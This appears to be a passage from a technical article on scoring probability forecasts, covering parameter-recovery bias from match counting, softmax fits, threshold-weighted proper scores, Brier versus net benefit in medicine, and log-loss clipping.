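When the same model generated the choices and was fitted to them, the estimates fell on both sides of the true value and moved closer to it with more trials. The nonlinear fits improved more slowly, as expected, because the nonlinear model's accuracy barely depends on h.

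With the wrong model, the estimates also became less scattered, but they clustered around a different value. The fitted parameter has no true value in these pairs, because the model that generated the choices doesn't contain it. Radillo and colleagues used h = 1 and γ ≈ 6.75 as reference values and acknowledge that this is arbitrary. Still, the last two rows show a problem that an ordinary recovery test can't detect, because it fits the same model it simulates. An analyst with two plausible models should therefore run the cross-fits as well.

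### Recovery by counting matches

For the fits by 0/1 loss, Radillo and colleagues used only matched models. They generated a million series of clicks and simulated a reference listener's choices. They simulated a second listener hearing the same clicks with independent noise, and counted how often the two made the same choice. They repeated this for every pair of discounting parameters on a grid, at noise levels of 0.1, 1 and 2.

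The second listener matched the reference most often when its discounting parameter was lower than the reference's. The gap was wider when there was more noise, when the reference listener discarded evidence quickly, and for the nonlinear model than for the linear one. A shortage of data can't explain this, because a percentage based on a million trials has a standard error of at most 0.05 points. A faulty search can't explain it either, because the match rate was computed at every point on the grid. An experimenter who fitted an animal's choices this way would tend to conclude that the animal held on to old evidence longer than it did.

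As with a single probability, this happens because counting matches favours models that are less variable than the data. If the listener answers "right" with probability 0.7 on a certain series of clicks, a copy of the listener with independent noise matches the listener's answer 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A model that answers "right" with probability 0.9 matches it 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time.

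Lower discounting makes a model less variable because the final total depends on more clicks, whose noise partly averages out. But it also makes the model slower to adjust when the sides swap. Both effects show up in an example with σ = 2 and ten clicks, one every 0.05 seconds, with the last 0.05 seconds before the end. The listener uses the linear model with γ = 6.75, and the alternative model has γ = 3.

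| Last ten clicks | Listener answers "right" | γ = 3 answers "right" | Copy matches listener | γ = 3 matches listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the right | 95% | 98% | 90% | 93% |
| Seven left, then three right | 70% | 45% | 58% | 48% |

The slower model produces more matches when the evidence is consistent but fewer just after a swap. The lost matches limit how far the fitted parameter can fall.

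The bias arises because these fits held the noise level at its true value, so changing the discounting was the only way to make the answers less variable. If the analyst could also fit the noise level of the linear model, the best match would have the true γ and no noise. That model always gives the listener's more common answer, because the sign of E determines which answer is more common and E doesn't depend on σ. The thresholded 0/1 loss would also recover γ, for the same reason. With the linear model, the analyst can therefore recover the discounting from matches, but not the noise level.

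Radillo and colleagues tested only simulated listeners with one unknown parameter, so their results don't show how large the bias would be in a fit to a real animal's choices. But they expect a similar bias wherever people fit models to noisy choices by counting how many the model matches.

### Agreement between people and models

The matching effect also matters for experiments that compare models with real people. *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* measured how consistent people are by showing them the same images twice. If a person gives the same answer on a share x of the repeats, the best possible model will agree with that person on a share between

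x and (1 + √(2x − 1))/2.

For x = 0.58, the upper limit is 0.70, which applies if the person gives their more common answer with probability 0.7 on every image. The lower limit applies if the person always gives the same answer on some images and guesses on the rest. A model's predictions can therefore match people's answers more often than people repeat their own answers, even if the model doesn't describe how they decide any better.

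Many researchers correct agreement for chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are unrelated. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, but this doesn't remove the advantage of a less variable model. Suppose a person says yes 70% of the time on half the items and 30% of the time on the other half. Chance agreement is 50%. A model that copies these probabilities agrees with the person 58% of the time, for a kappa of 0.16, while a model that always gives the person's more common answer agrees 70% of the time, for a kappa of 0.40.

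Differences between people can have a similar effect. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) uses a hypothetical example in which one person gets everything right and another gets everything wrong. A model that is right half the time agrees with each of them more than they agree with each other.

A suspiciously high match can also come from overfitting. In *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior*, Sifar and Srivastava asked 58 people to choose between gambles and safer options, then repeated the questions one or two weeks later. People's agreement with their own earlier choices had a kappa of 0.25. A standard model had scored 0.43 and 0.51 on two older data sets, but it scored only 0.23 on the new data. Sifar and Srivastava therefore suspect that earlier models were overfitted to the data used to judge them. The matching effect could have raised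 the model's score above 0.25 on the new data too, but it didn't.

### The softmax choice rule

Many models of choice have a parameter for how consistently a person picks the better option. In the softmax rule for two options, the probability of choosing A is

1/(1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))),

where V_A and V_B are the values of the options to the chooser. The sensitivity β is also called the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip, and as β grows it approaches a certain choice of the more valuable option. This is a logistic regression on the difference in value, with slope β and no intercept.

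Suppose the true β is 1, and the difference in value is 0.5, 1 or 2, equally often. The person then picks the better option 62%, 73% or 88% of the time. With unlimited data, the two criteria give these results.

| Fitted β | Expected matches | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 0.570 |
| 1 (true) | 64.2% | 0.537 |
| 2 | 70.0% | 0.617 |
| 5 | 73.8% | 1.189 |
| Infinite | 74.5% | infinite |

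The log loss is lowest at the true β. Matches keep increasing with β, as they did with the scale of the coefficients in logistic regression. The thresholded 0/1 loss is again the same for every positive β.

Computer searches usually limit the range of parameter values, which can disguise the problem. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted choice models by maximum likelihood with β restricted to between 0.001 and 100. If the same search maximized matches instead, and the values were known, it would push β toward 100 whatever the true sensitivity was. Wilson and Collins call an estimate at the edge of its allowed range a common warning sign.

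An overestimated β doesn't by itself show that the criterion is wrong. *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (2015) simulated choices among ten options and found that maximum likelihood estimates were also biased upwards. That bias disappears as the data grow, but the bias from counting matches does not. Large values of β are also hard to recover by any method, because different large values produce nearly the same behaviour. In an example by Wilson and Collins, with 1,000 choices between two slot machines, maximum likelihood recovered β best when it was between about 1 and 10.

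### Recovery when some choices are random

Guo and colleagues tested softmax models with several fitted parameters. One model describes how people learn from rewards and punishments when to press a button. The other describes how they choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. For each model, they simulated 200 people, repeated this 100 times, and fitted the model to the simulated choices with several losses, including the mean absolute error, which equals the expected sampled 0/1 loss. They then replaced 5% of the choices with coin flips to imitate lapses of attention.

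The table gives the correlation between true and fitted sensitivity. The capped log loss is explained below.

| Loss | Learning, no random choices | Learning, 5% random | Money, no random choices | Money, 5% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Capped log loss | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Absolute error | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Absolute error failed to recover sensitivity at all, as the matching argument predicts. Its results for the other parameters were mixed. In the learning task, the correlation for the learning rate was 0.49, compared with 0.69 for the log loss. In the money task, the correlation for the discount rate (how quickly a reward loses value with delay) was 0.01, compared with 0.70 for the log loss. The matching argument doesn't explain the discount rate result, because the discount rate affects which option is better. Guo and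 colleagues mention that absolute error needs more data and more search steps than the log loss, which may partly explain it.

With the log loss, a few careless choices can pull the estimate of β well below its true value, because a choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the total. The capped version of the loss is (1 − r^0.2)/0.2, where r is the probability the model gave to the choice that was made. This is 3.7 for r = 0.001 and never exceeds 5. Replacing 0.2 with 1 in the formula gives 1 − r, the expected sampled 0/1 loss, so the capped loss is a compromise between that loss and the log loss.

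The capped loss also inherits some of the bias. With unlimited data and no random choices, it multiplies the fitted log odds by 1/(1 − 0.2), so a true β of 4 comes out as 5. The correlations in the table don't show this, because multiplying every estimate by 1.25 leaves a correlation unchanged. The bias is harmless when ranking people by sensitivity, and the protection against careless choices is valuable there, but anyone who needs the choice probabilities themselves has to correct the bias.

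Another approach keeps the log loss and models lapses as a fixed probability that any choice is a coin flip. With 5% random choices, this raised the correlation for sensitivity to 0.53 in the learning task but lowered it to 0.34 in the money task. The extra parameter can have the same effect as low sensitivity, and the money task had only 60 choices per person, which gave little data to distinguish the two.

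One result favoured absolute error. Guo and colleagues simulated experiments that compared the learning rates of two groups, with a medium-sized true difference. Without random choices, log loss detected the difference in 93% of experiments and absolute error in 98%. With 5% random choices, the figures fell to 9% and 71%. A criterion that can't recover sensitivity may therefore still be useful for comparing another parameter between groups. A recovery test should measure the quantity the study is about.

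Simulating lapses covers only one way in which real people differ from a model. Wilson and Collins call even a successful recovery test a best-case scenario, because real behaviour probably comes from a process much more complicated than any model fitted to it.

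## Accuracy and proper scores as averages over decision thresholds

A recovery test checks a fit's parameters, but most people who use a forecast care about the decisions it leads to. A doctor uses a risk estimate to decide whether to treat, and a farmer uses a frost forecast to decide whether to cover a crop. Each has a decision threshold, which depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Accuracy measures the harm from these mistakes for people whose threshold is one half, while strictly proper scores add up the harm over the whole range of thresholds.

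### The cost of a decision

Suppose covering a crop costs 5 and frost does 100 of damage to an uncovered one. A farmer with perfect foresight would pay 5 before a frost and nothing otherwise. Compared with that, covering the crop on a mild night wastes 5, and leaving it uncovered in a frost loses an extra 95. Dividing by the 100 of damage gives 0.05 and 0.95. In general, if c is the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents, acting when no event occurs costs c and missing an event costs 1 − c. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this cost model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings.

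If the event has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c and not acting has an expected cost of p(1 − c). Acting is cheaper when

p(1 − c) > (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p > c.

If the forecasts are calibrated, the best threshold is therefore c, and the farmer should cover the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. If they are miscalibrated, another threshold may work better, and finding it amounts to recalibrating the forecasts.

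Accuracy is the case c = 1/2. Each mistake then costs one half, so the average cost is half the error rate, and accuracy equals 1 − 2 × (average cost). Accuracy is the right measure when users need only a yes or no and consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, for example when every misfiled document takes equally long to refile. Flores and colleagues argue that such cases are rare. In criminal sentencing, accuracy gives a wrongful imprisonment the same weight as a wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, a missed case can mean death and an unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction, but setting c = 1/2 counts these harms as equally bad for every patient.

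### Adding up the costs over all thresholds

Consider a forecast of 0.8 for an event that then happens. Users with thresholds below 0.8 acted, so they lose nothing. Users with thresholds above 0.8 didn't act, and each loses 1 − c. If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost is

∫ (1 − c) dc from 0.8 to 1 = 0.2²/2 = 0.02.

If the event doesn't happen, the users with thresholds below 0.8 acted for nothing, and the average cost is

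∫ c dc from 0 to 0.8 = 0.8²/2 = 0.32.

The Brier scores for this forecast are 0.04 and 0.64, twice the equal-weight averages. For any forecast q, the same calculation gives (1 − q)²/2 if the event happens and q²/2 if it doesn't, so the equal-weight average is always half the Brier score.

For the log loss, weight each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)). One factor cancels in each integral:

∫ (1/c) dc from 0.8 to 1 = −ln 0.8 = 0.223,

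∫ (1/(1 − c)) dc from 0 to 0.8 = −ln 0.2 = 1.609.

These are the log losses for a forecast of 0.8, with no factor of 2 to correct. (The weights have an infinite total, so the log loss is strictly a weighted sum and not an average.)

Every proper score has such a representation, apart from technical exceptions. To see why, raise a forecast slightly, from just below q to just above it. Only users with thresholds at q change their decision, from not acting to acting. Each saves 1 − q if the event happens and loses q if it doesn't, so the expected change in cost is

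(1 − p)q − p(1 − q) = q − p.

As we saw when fitting a single probability, the derivative of the expected loss for a smooth proper score is w(q)(q − p). The function w is therefore the weight that the score puts on users with threshold q. This weight is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(q(1 − q)) for the log loss.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, found this representation while looking for ways to score students who assign a probability to each answer to a test question. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, credit the most general form to Schervish in 1989. That form also covers scores that put all their weight on a single threshold, such as the thresholded 0/1 loss, which puts it at one half. A score is strictly proper only if it puts some weight on every range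 of thresholds.

The factor of 2 is easy to omit. Flores and colleagues state that the Brier score equals the average cost with costs c and 1 − c, but their proof of a more general version ends with twice the average. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid the problem by using costs of 2c and 2(1 − c), so that the average is exactly the Brier score and the cost at c = 1/2 is exactly the error rate. Omitting the factor doesn't change which forecast ranks first, but it doubles the estimated cost when scores are converted into money. If a missed event causes damage of 100, a Brier score of 0.14 means an average avoidable cost of 7 per case, not 14.

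### The thresholds behind each score

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a forecaster says 0.9. Only users with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 make a worse decision than they would with the true probability, and a user with threshold c loses c − 0.7 on average. Adding up these losses with the Brier weights gives 0.04, and with the log loss weights 0.154, the same excess losses as before. Accuracy has all its weight at one half, which isn't between 0.7 and 0.9, so its excess is zero. For the same reason, a change in a forecast can affect accuracy only if it crosses one half.

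The log loss weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 1,001 at 0.1%. Thresholds between 0.1% and 1% have a total weight of 2.31, nearly three times the 0.81 for thresholds between 40% and 60%. Under the Brier score, the range from 40% to 60% has 22 times the weight of the range from 0.1% to 1%. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the log loss rises from 4.61 to 6.91, but the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998. The lower forecast harms users with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, who would have acted on the higher one. If the forecast is 0, even users who would act on the smallest probability don't act, and their total weight under log loss is infinite.

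Whether these users deserve so much weight is a value judgment. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected in 1998 that the logarithmic score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call something extremely improbable impossible. They also cite a comparison of solar flare forecasts in which the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite log loss, against 0.587 for Trinity.

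One can plot the average loss against the threshold before choosing weights. Dimitriadis and colleagues call the result a Murphy curve. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's flare forecasts had a lower curve than the Korean ones at every threshold, so they were better for every user and under every proper score. When two curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights.

Buja and colleagues also use the weights in fitting. They design proper scores with most of their weight near the threshold of interest and minimise them in place of the log loss. They expect this to help linear models most, because these often can't match the true probabilities everywhere, and flexible models less. Maximising utility directly also fits a model for a decision, but utility is a step function and these scores are smoother.

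### Measures in published research

To find out which measures researchers use, Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify the papers with yes/no classifiers and list the measures those papers reported.

Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, 61.3% at FAccT and 33.6% at CHIL. AUC-ROC was the most common measure at CHIL, where it appeared in 78.8% of papers, and was second to accuracy at the other two conferences. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event. AUC-PR is a related measure based on precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of events that are correctly predicted). It appeared in 8.7% of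 papers at ICML, 2.9% at FAccT and 27.7% at CHIL. Proper scores appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

The researchers confirmed the pattern with a second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and checked a few papers by hand. They found the counts for accuracy and the two AUC measures reliable. The count of proper scores is less certain, because the summary the first model filled in had entries for mean squared error and cross-entropy but none for the Brier score.

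Flores and colleagues recommend choosing a measure based on whether the user decides each case separately or selects a fixed number of cases, such as patients for ten intensive care beds. They say the choice should also depend on whether the person comparing models already knows the threshold for separate decisions or the number of places to fill.

| Type of decision | Threshold or number known | Threshold or number uncertain |
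|---|---|---|
| Each case separately | Net benefit, or accuracy if c = 1/2 | Brier score or log loss |
| A fixed number of cases | Precision or recall among the chosen cases | AUC-ROC or AUC-PR |

Net benefit is the share of all cases that are true positives, minus c/(1 − c) times the share that are false positives. It equals the event's overall frequency minus (average cost)/(1 − c), so at any one threshold it ranks models as the average cost does.

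The second row is different because the number of positive predictions is fixed. If the user chooses K cases, P events occur in total and the K cases include H of them, the total cost is

c(K − H) + (1 − c)(P − H) = cK + (1 − c)P − H.

Only H depends on the model, so the best model is the one that finds the most events, whatever c is. Hand showed in 2009 that AUC-ROC is also an average loss when the forecasts are calibrated, but the thresholds in that average follow the distribution of the model's own forecasts. Flores and colleagues object to using AUC-ROC for separate decisions, because how bad it is to miss a cancer can't be inferred from a model's forecasts.

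Flores and colleagues conclude that most real decisions belong in the top right of the table, where researchers report the recommended measures least. The survey supports the claim about reporting better than the claim about where most decisions belong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reading suggested that separate decisions were overwhelmingly common, but they left this out of their results because it required more complex reasoning. They didn't count how often the threshold was uncertain.

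### An objection from medicine

An average over all thresholds includes many that no user would choose. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, give the example of a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes is a fairly benign operation. A surgeon might therefore operate whenever the risk of spread is at least 5%, a threshold that treats a missed case as 19 times worse than an unnecessary operation.

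Among 100 patients, 20 of whom have the disease, a sensitive test misses 1 case and gives 40 false alarms, while a specific test misses 10 cases and gives 4. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit is 0.169 for the sensitive test and 0.098 for the specific one. But if a positive result counts as a forecast of 1 and a negative result as a forecast of 0, the Brier score equals the error rate. It is then 0.41 for the sensitive test and 0.14 for the specific one, so the specific test scores better even though it misses half the cases.

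Replacing 0 and 1 with the true frequency of disease after each result changes the scores to 0.139 for the sensitive test and 0.117 for the specific one, which doesn't reverse the ranking. Other summary measures can have the same problem. Assel and Vickers (2025) found in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall with equal weight, also favoured a more specific test where missing a cancer could be fatal. For the two tests here, F1 is 0.48 for the sensitive test and 0.59 for the specific one.

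A single forecast can show the same conflict. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example, taken from earlier work, of an event with a 10% chance. A forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score (0.10) than a forecast of 25% (0.1125). The forecast of 0 leads to the wrong decision for thresholds below 10%, and the forecast of 25% does so for thresholds between 10% and 25%. The second range is wider, but a doctor with a threshold of 5% is in the first, and has an expected loss of 0.095 with the forecast of 0 and 0.045 with the forecast of 25%.

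Assel and colleagues' objection is narrower than the title of their 2017 paper suggests. They accept that the Brier score is proper, and have used it themselves in the early stages of building models, but they object to using it to decide whether doctors should adopt a test or which of two tests is better. For those decisions they recommend decision curve analysis, which plots net benefit against the threshold over a plausible range. The plot gives a clear answer when one test has the higher net benefit throughout the range, but not when the curves cross.

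### Scores for a plausible range of thresholds

Flores and colleagues reply that the average need not include every threshold. Suppose surgeons' thresholds are spread evenly between 5% and 20%. The average cost of the sensitive test at threshold c is

0.40c + 0.01(1 − c) = 0.01 + 0.39c.

For the specific test it is

0.04c + 0.10(1 − c) = 0.10 − 0.06c.

The two tests have equal loss at c = 0.20, and the sensitive test has the lower loss below that. Both formulas are linear in c, so the average loss over the range equals the loss at the range's midpoint, 12.5%.

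| Strategy | Cost at 5% | Cost at 20% | Average, 5% to 20% | Average, 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.030 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.205 |
| Specific test | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.070 |
| Operate on everyone | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Operate on no one | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.100 |

The last column is half the Brier score. The specific test has the lower average loss there because its loss is lower at thresholds above 20%, which make up four fifths of the full range. Restricting the range reverses the ranking.

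These averages are for surgeons who follow the test result. But 11.6% of patients with a negative result on the specific test have the disease, so a surgeon with a threshold of 5% should operate even when that test is negative. Allowing for this lowers the specific test's average loss from 0.093 to 0.080, still well above the sensitive test's 0.059.

For forecasts that take many values, Flores and colleagues give a shortcut that avoids integration. Move every forecast below 5% up to 5% and every forecast above 20% down to 20%, and compute the Brier score. Then do the same with the outcomes in place of the forecasts, subtract the second score from the first, and divide by the width of the range. For the sensitive test this gives

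(0.1476 − 0.1300)/0.15 = 0.1175.

This is again twice the average cost. They give a similar formula for the log loss, which averages evenly over the log odds of the threshold instead. The printed formula has the wrong sign, so costs come out negative. With the sign corrected, it gives 0.053 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific one.

Flores and colleagues also reran the comparison by Assel and colleagues on a million simulated cases. The restricted Brier score ranked the strategies in almost the same order as net benefit at a 5% threshold. The main exception was operating on everyone, which does well at 5% but badly at 20%. One result looks like an error. A model labelled as underestimating risk had a better Brier score than the well-calibrated version of the same model (0.15 against 0.17). With so many cases, the well-calibrated version should have the better score under a strictly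 proper rule, as it did in the original paper (0.139 against 0.154).

Their example with real data concerns tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer. Published treatment thresholds range from a risk of 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared two logistic regressions with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They had modified one of the XGBoost versions to focus on a threshold of 2%. This version had the worst Brier score over all thresholds, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. But it had the best score when only thresholds between 1.66% and 3% were counted, 0.000545 compared with 0.000662. A hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model with the lowest loss at the thresholds doctors use.

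A restricted score is proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts on the same side of the range get the same score for the same outcome. With a range of 5% to 20%, forecasts of 30% and 90% score the same, so a good score doesn't show that the high probabilities are right. Someone must also choose the range, as in decision curve analysis.

Averaging over thresholds also requires a common unit of loss. Flores and colleagues hold the loss from an untreated event constant and let the burden of treatment vary with c. Net benefit instead holds the net gain from a true positive constant, which they consider inconsistent when patients value survival equally but disagree about side effects. Their version assumes that the burden of treatment is the same whether or not the patient has the disease.

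### Estimating a score from single threshold questions

A proper score is a weighted sum of penalties at individual thresholds, so one can estimate it without seeing any probabilities. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) query a model once per case to learn whether its probability is at least t, drawing t at random each time. If the event happened and the probability was below t, the penalty is 1 − t. If the event didn't happen and the probability was at least t, the penalty is t. Otherwise the penalty is zero. Twice the average penalty is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score.

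Suppose the hidden forecast is 0.8 and the event happens. A threshold t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is above 0.8 one time in five, and when it is, the doubled cost averages 0.2. The expected cost is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is the Brier score. For the log loss, the multiplier is 1/(t(1 − t)) instead of 2.

This is useful for language models whose providers hide the probabilities. Some providers let users add a constant to the model's internal score for a chosen word. Subtracting ln(t/(1 − t)) from the score for "true" makes the model answer "true" exactly when its probability for that answer, relative to "false", is at least t. Plaud and colleagues tested this by asking each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 1,000 questions, and every answer was the one the hidden probability implied. For their main experiments, they simulated the answers on two data sets of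 3,270 and 56,168 true-or-false questions.

Using random thresholds adds variance to the Brier score of at most 1/3 per case, so with 3,270 questions the typical error from this source is at most about 0.010. In the experiments, this error was below 0.007 for every model and data set. For the log loss, the extra variance has no upper limit. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.001, the extra variance for that case is about 951, because a few low thresholds produce very large losses and the rest produce small ones.

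The problem was worst for Qwen 2.5, whose probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1. On the smaller data set, the typical error in its log loss was about 1.15, more than the log loss from always forecasting one half (0.69). Drawing thresholds more often near 0 and 1, and adjusting the multiplier to match, reduced this error to 0.26. On the larger data set, the error fell from 0.15 to 0.029. The change also helped with two other models but made the results slightly worse for Llama 3.1.

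The same answers can be used to recalibrate a model. With 1,024 calibration questions, a version of temperature scaling that uses one threshold question per case achieved, on average, over 98% of the improvement possible with full access to the probabilities. Reconstructing each probability through repeated questions required five or six questions per case to do as well. The method works only for yes/no forecasts, and only when the provider offers the necessary setting. Swapping which of the letters A and B stood for "true" changed Mistral's probability for the same answer by 23 percentage points on average, so Plaud and colleagues assigned the letters at random.

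## Choosing and reporting a score for probability forecasts

A researcher has to choose a score before ranking finished models on events with known outcomes. Accuracy is a common choice in published research, but it can rank a worse forecaster above a better one.

Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities to a long run of independent events, each with a true probability of 0.6. One always says 0.99 and the other always says 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the first always predicts yes and the second always predicts no.

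| | Always 0.99 | Always 0.49 | Always 0.6 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Log loss | 1.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Brier score | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The second forecaster is far better by log loss and Brier score, and almost as good as someone who knows the true probabilities. The accuracy figures are still suitable for a user who needs only a yes or no and considers both kinds of error equally bad. But a user who took the 0.99 at face value might stake 99 to win 1 on each event, and would lose 39 per bet on average.

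Accuracy also misleads analysts choosing a model. In Harrell's simulation, it was highest for a model that left out a real predictor. *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* describes an extensive analysis that reached an accuracy of 0.97 when 98% of the cases had the outcome, so predicting the outcome for everyone would have been more accurate. Some analysts respond to such imbalance by discarding cases with the common outcome until both outcomes are equally frequent. Here they would keep one in 49 of those cases, which divides the odds by 49, so a case with a true probability of 0.98 would get a forecast of 0.5. Harrell objects that a classifier built this way doesn't apply to the original population.

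*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 230 prediction-market events, with access to news published up to each forecast date. When the models kept no notes between dates, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57.69% against 56.36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the better Brier score (0.554 against 0.564) and log score. These gaps are small for 230 events, so the difference in ranking between accuracy and the other two scores could be chance.

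### Log loss or Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, so in expectation they can disagree only about which of two wrong forecasts is worse. They differ most visibly in how much they penalize a confident miss. If an event happens after a forecast of one in a million, the log loss is 13.8 and the Brier score is just under 1. Averaged over 100 forecasts, that miss adds 0.138 to the log loss and 0.01 to the Brier score.

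Misses like this probably explain a result in *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026). *WORLDREASONER* tested Gemini 3 Pro on past questions, first with evidence up to a day before each question was resolved and then with live web access. With web access, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 91.7% and the Brier score fell from 0.162 to 0.077, but the log loss rose from 0.671 to 0.702. The model was wrong less often, but its wrong forecasts were apparently much more confident.

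The two scores also penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. The table gives the excess loss of three forecasts when the true probability is 0.7, with the spherical score for comparison.

| Excess loss | Forecast 0.5 | Forecast 0.87 | Forecast 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
| Brier score | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| Spherical score | 0.054 | 0.025 | 0.033 |

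Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far from the true probability of 0.7. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that for such pairs the Brier scores are equal, but the less confident forecast has the lower log loss and the more confident one has the lower spherical score. The log loss can also rank a closer forecast behind a more distant one. For example, a forecast of 0.87 is closer to 0.7 than 0.5 is, but its log loss is higher.

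*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls the choice between the scores a value judgment. It measures what a forecaster has at stake by the gap between the score if the event happens and the score if it doesn't. Under the log loss, raising a forecast from 1% to 2% changes this gap by 0.70, while raising it from 50% to 51% changes it by only 0.04. Under the Brier score, both changes are 0.02. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) draws the same contrast and suggests the spherical score for finely balanced events, such as tosses of a slightly biased coin, because it penalises errors most heavily near one half. The log loss therefore suits problems where the difference between 1% and 2% matters, such as dam failures. If such differences don't matter, the Brier score has the advantage that a few extreme forecasts are less likely to decide the ranking.

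With more than two outcomes, the log loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability. Suppose a forecast gives A a probability of 0.5 in a three-way race, and A wins. The log loss is 0.693 whatever the other two probabilities were. The Brier score, summed over all three candidates, is 0.375 if B and C had 0.25 each, and 0.5 if B had 0.5 and C had 0.

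*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), which describes a contest to forecast deaths in armed conflict, cites Winkler's 1969 result that, with more than two outcomes, the log score is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that happened. This property appeals to anyone who thinks forecasters shouldn't gain or lose by how they ranked the other outcomes. It is less attractive when outcomes are numbers, because a forecast of 9 deaths is better than one of 900 if 10 people die. The contest therefore used the log score as a secondary measure, alongside one that accounts for how far the forecast was from the outcome.

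Using only part of a forecast can also make a proper score improper. For multiple-choice questions, Chi and colleagues recorded only the chosen option and the confidence c in it, with a Brier penalty of (1 − c)² if the choice was right and c² if it was wrong. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected penalty is 0.25 for choosing the most likely option with a confidence of 0.5, but 0.16 for choosing the least likely with a confidence of 0.2. Their main measure is accuracy, which discourages this strategy. Recording a probability for every option would remove the problem.

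Harrell considers the log score the gold standard in theory, because of its link to maximum likelihood, but more often uses the Brier score because it is easier to interpret and to split into components. Both are easy to compute, and if they rank two models differently, listing the largest individual log losses will usually show why.

### Floors and clipping

Many evaluators put a floor under the probability before taking the logarithm, so that a single zero can't make the average infinite. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts readable rules from collections of decision trees, uses a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ and also reports the Brier score because that score needs no floor. An event that happens after a forecast of 0 has a log loss of 34.5 with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.9 with a floor of 0.001. One such event in 100 forecasts adds 0.345 to the average in the first case and 0.069 in the second, so log losses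 computed with different floors aren't comparable.

A floor can also reward false forecasts. Ye and colleagues compare models with the market by log score and raise the probability of the outcome that happened to 0.001 if it was lower. They leave the probabilities of the other outcomes alone. Suppose an event has a small true probability p. A forecast of 0 then has a loss of 6.91 if the event happens and no loss if it doesn't, so its expected loss is 6.91p. An honest forecast above the floor has an expected loss of

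−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ≈ p(1 − ln p).

The two are equal when 1 − ln p = 6.91, which gives p ≈ 0.0027, or e times the floor. For smaller p, a forecast of 0 has a lower expected loss than the honest forecast, so the score isn't proper. At p = 0.002, for example, the expected loss is 0.0144 for the honest forecast and 0.0138 for a forecast of 0. The difference is tiny, but the affected range grows with the floor. A floor of 0.01 would affect every event with a probability below about 2.7%, while the effect of a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ has no practical importance.

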